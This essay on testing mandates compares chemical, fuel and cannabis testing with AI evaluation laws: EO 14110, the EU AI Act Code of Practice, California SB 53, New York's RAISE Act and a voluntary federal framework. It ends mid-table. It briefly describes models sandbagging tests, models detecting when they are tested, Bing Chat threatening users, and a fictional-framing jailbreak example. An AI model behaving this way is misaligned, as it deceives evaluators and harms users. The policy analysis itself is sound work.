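# Testing mandates that require reports before a test method exists, and what they imply for AI evaluations

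## What a testing mandate consists of and the order in which its parts arrive

A testing mandate is a legal duty to test a product or activity and report the result to an authority or the public. In the United States, the subjects of such duties include the fuel economy of cars, the contaminants in drinking water and the potency of cannabis. Since 2023, governments have begun to place similar duties on the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The parts of a mandate do not always arrive together. Sometimes a regulator has a working test method before anyone has to use it. In other cases, firms report for years before anyone agrees on how to do the test, and most of the AI laws have started this way.

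### Two honest laboratories

In an invented example, a law requires every seller of cocoa powder to test each batch for lead and print the result on the tin, with a warning if the result is 20 micrograms per kilogram or more. The law does not specify a test method. One seller has a batch of ten sacks. Nine contain 10 micrograms of lead per kilogram and the tenth, from a different farm, contains 80, so the batch averages 17. The seller sends the batch to two laboratories.

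Laboratory A takes a scoop from the nearest sack, which happens to be one of the nine. It soaks the powder in a weak acid that extracts 60% of the lead, or 6 micrograms. Its instrument cannot detect less than 8 micrograms, so it reports "not detected". Laboratory B takes a scoop from every sack and mixes them. It boils the mixture in a strong acid that extracts nearly all the lead, and its instrument, which can detect a single microgram, measures 17. Laboratory B always rounds to the nearest ten, so it reports 20, and the tin needs a warning.

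The two reports differ by 20 micrograms, though nobody cheated. Sampling accounts for 7 of these (17 against 10) and preparation for 4 (10 against 6). The detection limit removed the remaining 6 from Laboratory A's result, and rounding added 3 to Laboratory B's.

Cannabis laboratories in the United States work under roughly these conditions. Reuters Legal News' *Testing Turmoil* (2025) reports that there are no universally accepted test methods, and that laboratories often write their own to meet each state's list of required tests. Each laboratory has to show that its method is accurate, but the results are still hard to compare.

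### The parts of a mandate

The cocoa law had a duty to report and a threshold, but none of the parts that belong between them. A complete mandate has six parts.

The **reporting duty** specifies who must report what, to whom and by when. Some mandates consist of little else. Under the U.S. Code's *Toxic chemical release forms* (2011), which Congress enacted in 1986, manufacturing plants with ten or more full-time employees must send a form each July to the state and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), stating how much of each listed chemical they released into air, water or land. A senior official must certify that the form is accurate and complete.

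The next part is the **quantity to be measured**, which measurement specialists call the measurand (Techniques de l'Ingénieur, *Glossary*). It needs to be defined because "the lead in a batch" could mean the average across all the sacks or the amount in the worst one. For fuel economy, the U.S. Code's *Calculation of average fuel economy* divides the number of cars a maker produced by a sum over its models, in which each model's term is the number of cars of that model divided by its miles per gallon. A maker of 1,000 cars that do 20 miles per gallon and 1,000 that do 40 therefore has an average of 2,000 / (50 + 25), or 26.7. The ordinary average would be 30, and a law that asked only for "average fuel economy" would have allowed either figure.

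The **protocol** is the written test method, detailed enough for two competent testers to carry out the same test. The California Department of Cannabis Control's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2023) records that officials drafting a protocol for measuring the active compounds in cannabis had to settle how finely a laboratory must grind a sample (to under a millimetre) and how long it must shake the tube (at least a minute). They also changed "should" to "shall" in several quality-control steps, because results can differ between laboratories if some skip a step.

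**Validation** means showing that a protocol measures what it is meant to measure, with a known error. A chemist could validate the cocoa test by adding 20 micrograms of lead to a kilogram of clean powder and checking how much the test detects. With Laboratory A's weak acid, the test would detect only 12 micrograms, so the chemist would find the fault before any seller relied on the test.

A validated protocol still needs a **competent tester**. California's cannabis statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, requires laboratories to meet general standards of competence for testing and calibration, including for sampling. Becoming competent also takes money and time. The California Department of Cannabis Control estimated that the main instrument for its protocol would cost about $60,000, and gave laboratories three months to buy equipment and train staff.

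The last part is the **threshold** that triggers action, such as the 20 micrograms that require a warning on the tin. Some mandates have none. For example, EPA's *Mandatory Reporting of Greenhouse Gases* (2009) requires companies to report emissions but not to cut them. A threshold for action differs from a size limit on the reporting duty, such as the 10,000 pounds of a chemical that a plant must use in a year before it has to file a toxic-release form.

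A drinking-water rule published in January 2001 contains nearly every part of a testing mandate (Federal Register, 2001). It covers every water system serving more than 10,000 people, plus a national sample of smaller ones. It lists thirteen chemicals, approves laboratory methods for measuring them, specifies where in the pipework samples must be taken, and addresses laboratory approval. It lacks only a threshold, because EPA wanted the data to decide whether to set one.

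### Reproducibility, detection limits and non-detects

If Laboratory B tests its mixture three times in an afternoon and gets 17, 16 and 18, its test is repeatable. AgroParisTech's *Repeatability/Reproducibility* uses that word for results obtained with the same procedure, operators, equipment and place over a short time. Reproducibility, which is harder to achieve, is how closely results agree when different laboratories test the same thing. Laboratory A would get "not detected" all afternoon, so each laboratory's results are repeatable, but the cocoa test is not reproducible because the two laboratories disagree. A reproducible test can also be wrong, since two laboratories that both used the weak acid could agree perfectly and both miss 40% of the lead.

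A detection limit is the smallest amount of a substance that a test can distinguish from none. Instruments give faint readings even when there is nothing to find, because of stray contamination or electrical noise, so laboratories also run blanks, which are samples known to contain none of the substance. EPA's *Method Detection Limit* defines the limit as the lowest measured concentration that a laboratory can report with 99% confidence that it differs from the blanks. The laboratory adds a small known amount of the substance to at least seven clean samples, measures them all and multiplies the standard deviation of the results by a statistical factor, which is 3.14 for seven samples. If Laboratory A's seven results had a standard deviation of 2.5 micrograms, this calculation would give 3.14 × 2.5, or about 8 micrograms. The laboratory then makes a similar calculation from its blanks and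 uses the higher figure as its limit.

The detection limit therefore depends as much on a laboratory's practices as on its instrument. EPA observed that many laboratories ran their seven samples just after servicing the instrument and fitting new parts, which gave a best-case figure. Since a 2016 revision, laboratories have had to spread the samples over the year. The calculation is also open to dispute. In 2009, EPA tested several procedures for setting such limits, using two analytical methods in three laboratories each, and none gave consistently accurate estimates.

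A non-detect means that the test found nothing, which does not prove that nothing is there. Laboratory A's scoop contained 10 micrograms of lead per kilogram. The laboratory had established only "less than 8 by this method", and even that was wrong about the powder, because the weak acid had not extracted all the lead. A seller who prints "lead-free" based on this result is claiming even more than the laboratory did.

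### The terms for testing AI models

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI model behave harmfully in order to find its weaknesses. A tester might ask a chatbot how to forge a prescription and, if it refuses, ask for a scene in a play in which a character explains the method to an apprentice. If the scene contains working instructions, the tester has found a weakness. The result is called a non-detect if the tester gives up after an hour without finding one.

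A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model *can* do something that could cause severe harm, such as help make a weapon, even if it normally would not. Testers might give a model forty practice computer networks and count how many it breaks into.

That count depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's full ability. It includes the wording of the prompts, the tools the model may use, any fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and the computing time. Suppose the model gets one try at each network, with a plain instruction, and breaks into 6. With ten tries at each, a set of hacking tools and some worked examples, it breaks into 19. A company could honestly report either count. Elicitation plays the same role in this test as the strong acid did in the cocoa test, and a company that reports "no dangerous capability found" after a light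 effort is in Laboratory A's position.

Reproducibility has to be defined differently for AI models, because the same model can give different answers to the same question on successive runs. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, argue that it should mean that the measured property stays stable under controlled variation, not that the outputs are identical. Under their scheme, testers first fix whatever they can, such as the software version and the random seed (the starting number for the model's random choices). They then deliberately vary the conditions and report how much the score changes. A model that breaks into 17, 19 and 20 networks on three runs might count as stable, but one that ranges from 6 to 19 would not, unless the testers could say which condition caused the difference. Bisconti and Galisai add that any such protocol has to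 be precise enough for independent laboratories to get similar results, yet flexible enough to include new methods of attack.

### Four orders of events

In some mandates, the test method comes before the duty to report. When Congress legislated on fuel economy in December 1975, it told EPA to keep the procedures already in use for model year 1975 cars, or to use ones with comparable results. The U.S. Code still requires EPA to issue any new procedure at least twelve months before the model year it applies to. For drinking water contaminants that had no legal limit yet, EPA sorted the candidates by whether their test methods were approved, being refined or still in development. According to EPA's *Final Monitoring Schedule Issued for Unregulated Drinking Water Contaminants* (1999), the list had 36 contaminants, and the agency began with the 12 that had methods available. The method also came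 first for cigarettes, although the reporting duty was only proposed. Peeler's *Cigarette Testing and the Federal Trade Commission* recounts that the Commission had a standard machine test for tar and nicotine in use by 1967 and proposed in 1970 to make the ratings compulsory in advertisements. It shelved the rule when the manufacturers agreed among themselves to print the ratings.

**The mandate and the test method can arrive together.** The 2009 greenhouse gas rule contained its own monitoring methods, although the American College of Environmental Lawyers (ACOEL, 2009) noted that companies could use the "best available" methods for the first quarter of 2010 while they prepared. Earlier, the Information Collection Rule of May 1996 had EPA gather data on disease-causing organisms in water, including the parasite *Cryptosporidium*. That rule also came with a method, but the method did not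 last. In its *Laboratory Quality Assurance Evaluation Program for Analysis of Cryptosporidium*, EPA declines to use the 1996 data to judge what laboratories can do now, because the methods were older and the quality controls were different.

California began requiring potency tests on legal cannabis in 2018, before it had a standard method for them. A 2021 law gave the state until January 2023 to produce one. It completed the method in July 2023, but the method applies only to dried flower.

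**Some mandates never specify a test method.** The U.S. Code section on toxic-release forms lets a plant report data it already has or, failing that, "reasonable estimates", and requires no new measurements. Since 2014, California has required companies that test self-driving cars to report when the software disengages and a human driver takes over, but it has not set a standard test drive for counting these events.

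| Duty | Year of duty | Year of protocol | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel economy of new cars | 1975 | In use for model year 1975 | Protocol before duty |
| Tar and nicotine ratings in cigarette advertisements | 1970, by industry agreement | 1967 | Protocol before duty |
| Unregulated contaminants in drinking water | From 1999 | Approved contaminant by contaminant | Protocol before duty |
| *Cryptosporidium* in water supplies | 1996 | 1996, since replaced | Both together |
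| Greenhouse gas emissions | 2009 | 2009 | Both together |
| Cannabis potency, California | 2018 | 2023, dried flower only | Duty first, protocol later |
| Toxic chemical releases | 1986 | None | Duty with no protocol |
| Self-driving car disengagements, California | 2014 | None | Duty with no protocol |
| AI model tests | 2023 to 2026 | None settled | Duty first; a protocol may or may not follow |

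The AI laws could still turn out like the rules for cannabis or like those for toxic releases. Bisconti and Galisai call evaluation practice immature, and Osborne and Barez (2026) see an urgent need for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI in *Flying blind into the AI age*.

### Three positions

The reporting-first position is that governments should require reports now and use them to develop the test method. The method-first position is that the reporting duty should wait until a validated protocol exists. Taylor (2026) comes close to this in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* by calling for public, standardized tests, though he does not ask for a delay. The open-method position is that the law should let firms choose their method but require them to justify it and let outsiders check the work.

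Their supporters disagree about facts at least as much as about principles, and four questions divide them:

- What do firms report when nobody prescribes a method?
- Does a spell of loose reporting lead to a sound method, or only to a store of figures that nobody can compare?
- Can a regulator change a protocol once it is fixed, or does lock-in follow, meaning that the old protocol stays in use after better ones exist because laws, data series and products depend on it?
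- Does experience with chemicals, cars and cigarettes carry over to AI models, which developers update often and which may answer the same question differently twice?

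## AI laws that require test reports without fixing the test

Between October 2023 and August 2026, the US government, the European Union and three American states set up arrangements for testing the most capable AI models. None of the published texts contains a testing protocol. For now, each relies on a substitute, such as guidance that an agency has yet to write or a plan that the developer writes for itself.

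| Law or framework | What developers report | What stands in for a protocol | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Red-teaming results, to the federal government | Future guidance and, until then, any tests already done | Signed October 2023, revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Evaluation results, to the EU's AI Office | A voluntary Code of Practice | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
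| California SB 53 | A safety framework and risk summaries, mostly to the public | The developer's own framework | In force from January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as California | The developer's own framework | In force from January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same as California | The developer's own framework, with compulsory outside evaluation | Approved by June 2026 |
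| US voluntary framework | Nothing compulsory | A classified benchmark | Ordered June 2026, finalised August 2026 |

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health, for example by helping an amateur make a biological weapon. The companies had to report what they were training, how they protected it from theft and how it performed in red-teaming.

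The red-teaming results were supposed to be based on testing guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement standards. But a different section of the order gave NIST 270 days, until late July 2024, to write that guidance. The reporting requirement was due in late January, six months earlier.

Until the guidance arrived, an interim rule required companies to hand over the results of any red-teaming they had done on four dangers: making biological weapons easier to obtain, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. The rule did not require anyone to run a test. A company that had spent three months asking its model for help with pathogens had to report the results, while a company that had never asked had nothing to report and lost nothing by not asking.

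The order defined red-teaming as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system. That definition would cover both an afternoon's work by two employees and a six-month project by fifty specialists.

Deciding which models counted raised the same problem, because the definition of a dual-use foundation model depended on what the model could do, and a company could establish that only by testing it. As a stopgap, the order set a threshold based on the computing power used in training: 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. A company can calculate this figure without testing the model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens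 therefore takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 10^26 operations.

NIST published draft guidance on managing the misuse of such models in July 2024, on schedule. The draft recommended practices, such as anticipating how people might misuse a model and measuring that risk before release, but it did not set tasks or pass marks. A second draft followed in January 2025. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. The proposed rule kept the 10^26 limit and did not prescribe a test either.

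Neither document was final when President Trump returned to office in January 2025. He revoked the order on his first day, according to the law firm Lewis Brisbois (2026). A later order, reproduced in *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, required officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked one.

The public knows little about the reports that companies filed. The White House announced in January 2024 that the Commerce Department was using the Defense Production Act to compel developers to share their safety test results. Section 4.2 of the order sent those results to the government but did not require their publication, and the government has not published them. The order was in force for nearly fifteen months, but it gave outsiders no figures they could use to compare or improve test methods.

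### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, comes closest to requiring a protocol. Article 55(1)(a) requires developers to evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools" that reflect the state of the art, and to document their red-teaming. The duty covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American limit. According to the European Commission, only a small number of companies make such models.

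The duty took effect on August 2, 2025, when no such standardised protocols existed. The Act allows for this by letting developers use a code of practice to show that they comply until Europe's standards bodies produce a technical standard. Independent experts finished the Code's Safety and Security chapter in July 2025. Its drafters, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), acknowledge in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that finding the most effective methods "remains an evolving challenge".

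Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that declines, as Meta did in 2025, has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The benefit of signing is less clear. A signatory has a recognised way to show compliance, but regulators could still find against it. The drafters wrote that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and the Act reserves the "presumption of conformity", under which regulators assume that a company complies, for companies that follow a finished technical standard. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, nevertheless describes this presumption as a benefit of signing.

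### What the Code of Practice asks of a test

The Code requires evaluations that are at least "state of the art", but it does not prescribe particular tests. The glossary defines "state of the art" as going beyond "best practice", which means whatever methods the developers of these models accept as the best at the time. The requirement therefore rises as developers improve, without anyone having to amend a law. But nobody can look up what it requires on a given day, and a company and a regulator could honestly disagree about it.

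Samwald and colleagues give examples of suitable methods, including sets of questions, red-teaming and human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model's help. Some of the testing has to be open-ended so that testers can discover unexpected behaviour.

Evaluations must also meet three scientific criteria. Results must reflect the model rather than a fault in the test (internal validity), hold outside the test (external validity), and be reproducible. In effect, each company has to validate its own tests, and the Code gives no figure for how closely repeated results must agree.

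The requirements for elicitation are more specific. Testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as people who might misuse it could, and give it the kind of tools it would have in ordinary use. In the earlier example of the practice networks, a signatory could not stop at 6 break-ins if real hackers could match the extra attempts and tools that raised the count to 19. Testers must also guard against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

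Good elicitation takes time, and the drafters consider 20 working days appropriate for most evaluations. Testers should have a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible, because a model that refuses to answer may still be able to. They also need enough staff and computing power to repeat tests and fix software bugs that would lower the score. A company must normally bring in qualified outside evaluators in addition to its own team. If it searches and finds none, it can go ahead without them, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

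Companies set that threshold themselves. For the main risks, each company defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model has not yet reached. It then explains which tiers it considers acceptable and why. It must add a safety margin for problems such as weak elicitation, but the Code does not specify the margin's size. Two companies could therefore get the same score on the same test and reach opposite decisions about release.

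The results go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, in a document called a Model Report. Among other things, it must contain:

- all evaluation results that help to explain the model's risks, with the tasks, the scoring and the elicitation behind them;
- at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- the access and resources that internal and outside testers had;
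- the company's reasons for considering the risk acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold.

If the cocoa sellers had to file reports like this, an official would see that Laboratory A took one scoop and used a weak acid. The official still could not compare its result directly with Laboratory B's, but would know why they differed and which to trust. Under the Code, an AI company must also be ready to justify its choice of method if the AI Office asks. In practice, the Code is closer to the open-method position than the words "standardised protocols" suggest.

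The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office thinks a company is acting in good faith, the company can send a shorter interim report by then and the full one up to 15 working days later. The company must normally update the report on its most capable models every six months, and also if better evaluation methods undermine its original conclusion about the risk. These update rules give the Code some protection against lock-in to an outdated test.

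A company can skip the outside evaluation if its new model is similar to one already assessed, scores no higher on simple benchmarks and has no known difference that would add much risk. The public also sees far less than the AI Office does, because companies have to publish only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

### What changed in August 2026

The Commission could not enforce any of this for the first year. Its powers to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls began on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also fine companies. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The EU has postponed the separate deadlines for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

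The new powers made a poor report riskier for developers, but developers are as free as before to choose the test method. Access to the models may matter most, because it lets officials repeat a company's test or try a harder one. Previously they had only the company's own account. A developer that reported 6 break-ins after a light effort would risk having the AI Office find the other 13.

### California, New York and Illinois

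The state laws require less detail. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared nine schemes for governing advanced AI, including state bills, the EU Code and a proposal by the developer Anthropic. It found four requirements in all nine: developers must write a safety framework, publish it, assess the risks of their models and act to reduce those risks.

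California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's revoked order, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each of these developers must publish a framework that explains how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, which is roughly a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. When the developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and discloses how far outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments of the risks from its internal use of its models.

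The law leaves the method to the developer. The framework has to describe how the developer takes account of national and international standards and industry best practice, but it does not have to adopt a particular test. Suppose one developer promises in its framework to make a single plain attempt at each of the forty practice networks, runs exactly that test and truthfully reports 6 break-ins. A second developer promises ten attempts with hacking tools, and reports 19. Both have complied, because the state can penalise a developer that breaks its own framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and neither has done so.

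A summary can also omit the details that would explain the difference. Unlike the EU Code, SB 53 does not require developers to describe elicitation or supply sample outputs, though it gives the public more information than the EU guarantees.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act passed the legislature in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The amended version closely follows California's law and takes effect on January 1, 2027. The main difference is the deadline for reporting incidents, which is 72 hours in New York and normally 15 days in California. Illinois's SB 315 also has reporting duties similar to California's, but it requires outside evaluation.

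California and New York both considered requiring outside evaluation, then dropped the requirement. According to CSIS, California's legislators added it to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it from the final text. The first version of New York's RAISE Act also included it, but it met fierce opposition. Both laws now require developers only to disclose whether they used outside evaluators.

The strictest state AI bills have failed, and the ones that became law largely mirror what companies were already doing. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. None of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan includes that requirement. Anthropic published its own proposal during the debates as a recommendation to legislators. Because the laws grew out of company practice,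 and companies test in different ways, the laws were unlikely to set a common test protocol.

The state reporting duties may not last. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override the ones it considers burdensome. CSIS argues that the state laws should instead serve as a model for a federal one. If Congress copied their reporting duties unchanged, the federal law would also require test reports without specifying a test method.

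### The voluntary federal framework

The Trump administration's scheme has a test but no requirement to take it, the reverse of the state laws. The administration had generally opposed AI regulation. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. According to CSIS, the White House then briefly considered having the government review the most capable models before release. But the order that President Trump signed on June 2 made participation voluntary.

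Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack. A developer can ask the government to assess a model that is still in development. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether the model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The developer and the government then choose partners for early access, to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

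A developer can decline all of this. The White House emphasises in its accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that the order does not authorise compulsory licensing or pre-clearance. The law firm WilmerHale adds in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* that the government cannot veto a launch and that developers keep control of their release dates.

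The benchmark is also narrower than the testing in Biden's order because it covers hacking but not biological weapons or self-replication. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has separate voluntary agreements with companies to evaluate models before release. CSIS lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI among the signatories.

The agencies met their August 1 deadline (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The announcement came days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. The official who announced the tests did not immediately explain what metrics the government would use or how it would report the results (Rozen 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The White House also withheld the framework and the date when companies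 would start using it (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It still had not released the framework as of September 10 (CBS News 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

It is reasonable for the government to keep its hacking tasks secret. If it published them, the solutions could end up in the training data for later models, and high scores would then reflect memory rather than skill. The tasks might also give real attackers ideas. But the government could publish how many attempts a model gets, what tools it has and how much its score varies between runs without revealing the tasks. Without these details, outsiders cannot judge whether the benchmark is a validated protocol or just a collection of difficult exercises.

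Mingyan Liu raises a related objection in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 9, 2026). The order contains no public definition of a covered frontier model, and the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the standard is faulty, no independent expert could notice. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards, while government agencies keep the final decision. Many of the centres' staff already work on classified projects, and the centres do not depend on money from AI developers because their contracts restrict outside work.

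## The case for requiring reports before a method exists

Some of the people whose work shaped these laws defend requiring reports before a test method exists. They argue that nobody can design a good test for the most capable AI models without knowing what developers have already found, and that a reporting duty is the fastest way to learn it.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments have to make AI policy before they have much evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace guide to implementing California's SB 53, calls this an "evidence dilemma". Because AI changes so quickly, a government that acts early may entrench ineffective policies, while one that waits may leave society vulnerable to serious risks. The term comes from an international scientific report by 96 experts, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*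 (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) quotes. The experts warned that after a sudden leap in AI capabilities, it might be too late to reduce the risks.

Supporters of early reporting think governments can require reports before they have enough evidence to restrict a product. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) distinguish rules about what developers may do with their systems from rules about how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is the first kind and a compulsory nutrition label is the second. Weak evidence that an ingredient is harmful may be a good reason to postpone a ban, but not the label, which gives researchers information about who is eating how much of what. For AI, they conclude, "our first regulatory goal must be producing evidence". A reporting rule that covers the wrong company by mistake only creates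 some unnecessary paperwork for that company.

But a reporting duty can become entrenched. Singer, Bateman and colleagues expect California's first decisions, such as which companies to cover and how detailed their safety frameworks must be, to affect how the state manages AI risks for years. The California report describes how this happened with the internet, whose designers wrote the original protocols for a small community of users who trusted each other. In 1988, a graduate student's program spread to between 5% and 10% of all connected machines within a day, yet the underlying weaknesses survived into the commercial internet. Bommasani and colleagues take this as a reason to act early, before a bad design becomes entrenched. It is an equally good reason to worry that an early reporting form will be badly designed and hard to replace.

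Their answer is to plan for revision. For reports of AI accidents, they recommend that an agency start with a narrow list of reportable events and revise it after studying the reports it receives. An agency could treat test reports the same way. SB 53 does a little of this by requiring a state department, from 2027, to advise every year on whether to update the law's thresholds (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*). However, that review concerns which models and companies the law covers, not how the companies test.

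### What the companies know

The case for reporting rests on the claim that AI companies know more about their models than anyone else does. Bommasani and colleagues compare them with oil companies. In 1968, a study for the American Petroleum Institute linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas, and ExxonMobil's researchers later projected global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy. In public, the industry emphasised the uncertainty of climate science. Bommasani and colleagues argue that a government without access to a company's research has to take the company's word, though they say they are not accusing AI companies of the oil industry's motives.

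AI companies have also kept useful information to themselves. In February 2023, Microsoft released Bing Chat, a web-browsing assistant that sometimes threatened users. Microsoft fixed the problem but, according to Casper and colleagues, never published a report on what had caused it. In a 2024 index, 14 major developers scored an average of 47% for openness about their models' risks and 31% for openness about what they were doing to reduce those risks.

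Some of the evidence may not exist until a law requires it. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice to companies not to put dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could show the document to a jury. They argue that companies will therefore avoid documenting dangers unless required to.

This is in tension with another argument for reporting, that it adds little burden. Bommasani and colleagues say that companies already produce much of the information for their own use, and Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already promised to carry out risk assessments. Both arguments could be true of the same company, which might have many test scores but no frank memo about what they imply. It could easily hand over the scores, but writing the memo would be a greater burden, mainly because of how a court might later use it.

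### How reports could lead to a method

A regulator writing a protocol today would have to guess which details matter. Bommasani and colleagues describe current evaluation techniques as "nascent and ad hoc", with no common standard for measuring how much AI adds to what people can do. They also cite evidence that models can often detect when someone is testing them, in which case a test may understate the danger. A protocol written before anyone had noticed this would not have included a check for it.

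Reports could supply the missing details. If the developers who reported 6 and 19 break-ins in the earlier example also described how they ran their tests, a regulator who read both reports would learn that a protocol has to fix the number of attempts and the choice of tools. A duty to report also gives each company a reason to employ people who can run the test, and the regulator a reason to employ people who can understand it. Customers and journalists who see conflicting figures may start asking for a common test. Casper and colleagues would let judges compare a developer's documentation with that of its competitors, which would add pressure from the courts.

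Requiring reports does not pay for the regulator's staff, though. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that administering and reviewing compulsory reports of cyberattacks will cost the US government billions of dollars over ten years. Test reports will not lead to a method if nobody has the time or skill to read them.

One small example of this process is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of whether AI models can help with chemical or biological weapons. It responds to published reports that often failed to convey the limits of the tests. Two months later, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' recent reports with the standard. The reports varied considerably, and each developer could have improved its own by borrowing from the others. This is roughly what we would expect if the reporting-first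 position were right, but it is limited support. Developers published the reports that prompted STREAM before any of the state laws took effect, so a legal duty was not necessary. STREAM also covers only what to disclose about a test, which is easier to agree on than how to run it.

The comparison also helps to answer the objection that reports based on different methods are useless because nobody can compare the results. A reader cannot rank two models that scored 6 and 19 on different tests, but can compare the tests and ask the first developer why it stopped after one attempt. The reader can do this only if the reports describe the elicitation, which SB 53 does not require. Developers may also have reasons to leave it out. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* suggests that the details could help attackers or be commercially valuable.

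Another objection is that a published result reassures people whether or not it means anything. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests generally cannot rule out a given harmful capability. Few members of the public who read "no dangerous capability found" will know that. Some developers have made their models look safer by reporting only tests with the safeguards on, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)*. Bommasani and colleagues also warn that people may mistake test results for assurances of safety.

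Their remedy is for companies to also disclose how much time and access outside testers had and whether the company paid them, so that readers can judge how much to trust a result. Supporters can also point out that companies publish flattering results anyway, and that a mandate at least obliges them to publish the unflattering ones too. But someone has to catch companies that leave those out. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, complains in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to do so and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of its attorney general. I expect specialists to read the reports sceptically, but that does little to help other readers.

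Support also comes from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets. Its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls compulsory transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That reason supports requiring reports without a protocol, but it does not imply that a protocol should follow, since AI might also change faster than a protocol can. The other sources of support are less independent than they look, because Scott Singer was a lead writer of both the California report and the Carnegie guide, and SB 53 draws on the California report.

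### Whether companies would test less

A reporting duty could defeat its own purpose. If a company has to report whatever it finds, it may decide not to look.

Economists noticed long before the AI laws that requiring disclosure can discourage testing. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) studied sellers who can test their products and found, paradoxically, that a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. If disclosure is voluntary, buyers suspect that a silent seller is hiding something. A mandate leads them to assume instead that the seller has not tested, which gives sellers an acceptable reason for having nothing to report.

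*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models companies that have to pay to learn how risky their products are. When disclosure is mandatory, the public learns everything the companies know, but the companies choose to learn less than they would under voluntary disclosure because they cannot withhold bad results. Either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, depending on which effect is larger.

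An invented example shows how much the wording of the duty matters. A developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model could help someone make a weapon. It can choose between two tests:

- A thorough test costs $1 million and always finds the danger if it exists. A clean result attracts $3 million in extra business.
- A light test costs $0.1 million and finds a real danger only one time in ten. A clean result impresses nobody.

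If a bad result from either test becomes public, the developer loses $10 million. The table gives the developer's average gain or loss, in millions of dollars, under three rules. The last rule includes a $5 million fine for not testing.

| Rule | No test | Light test | Thorough test | Best choice for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
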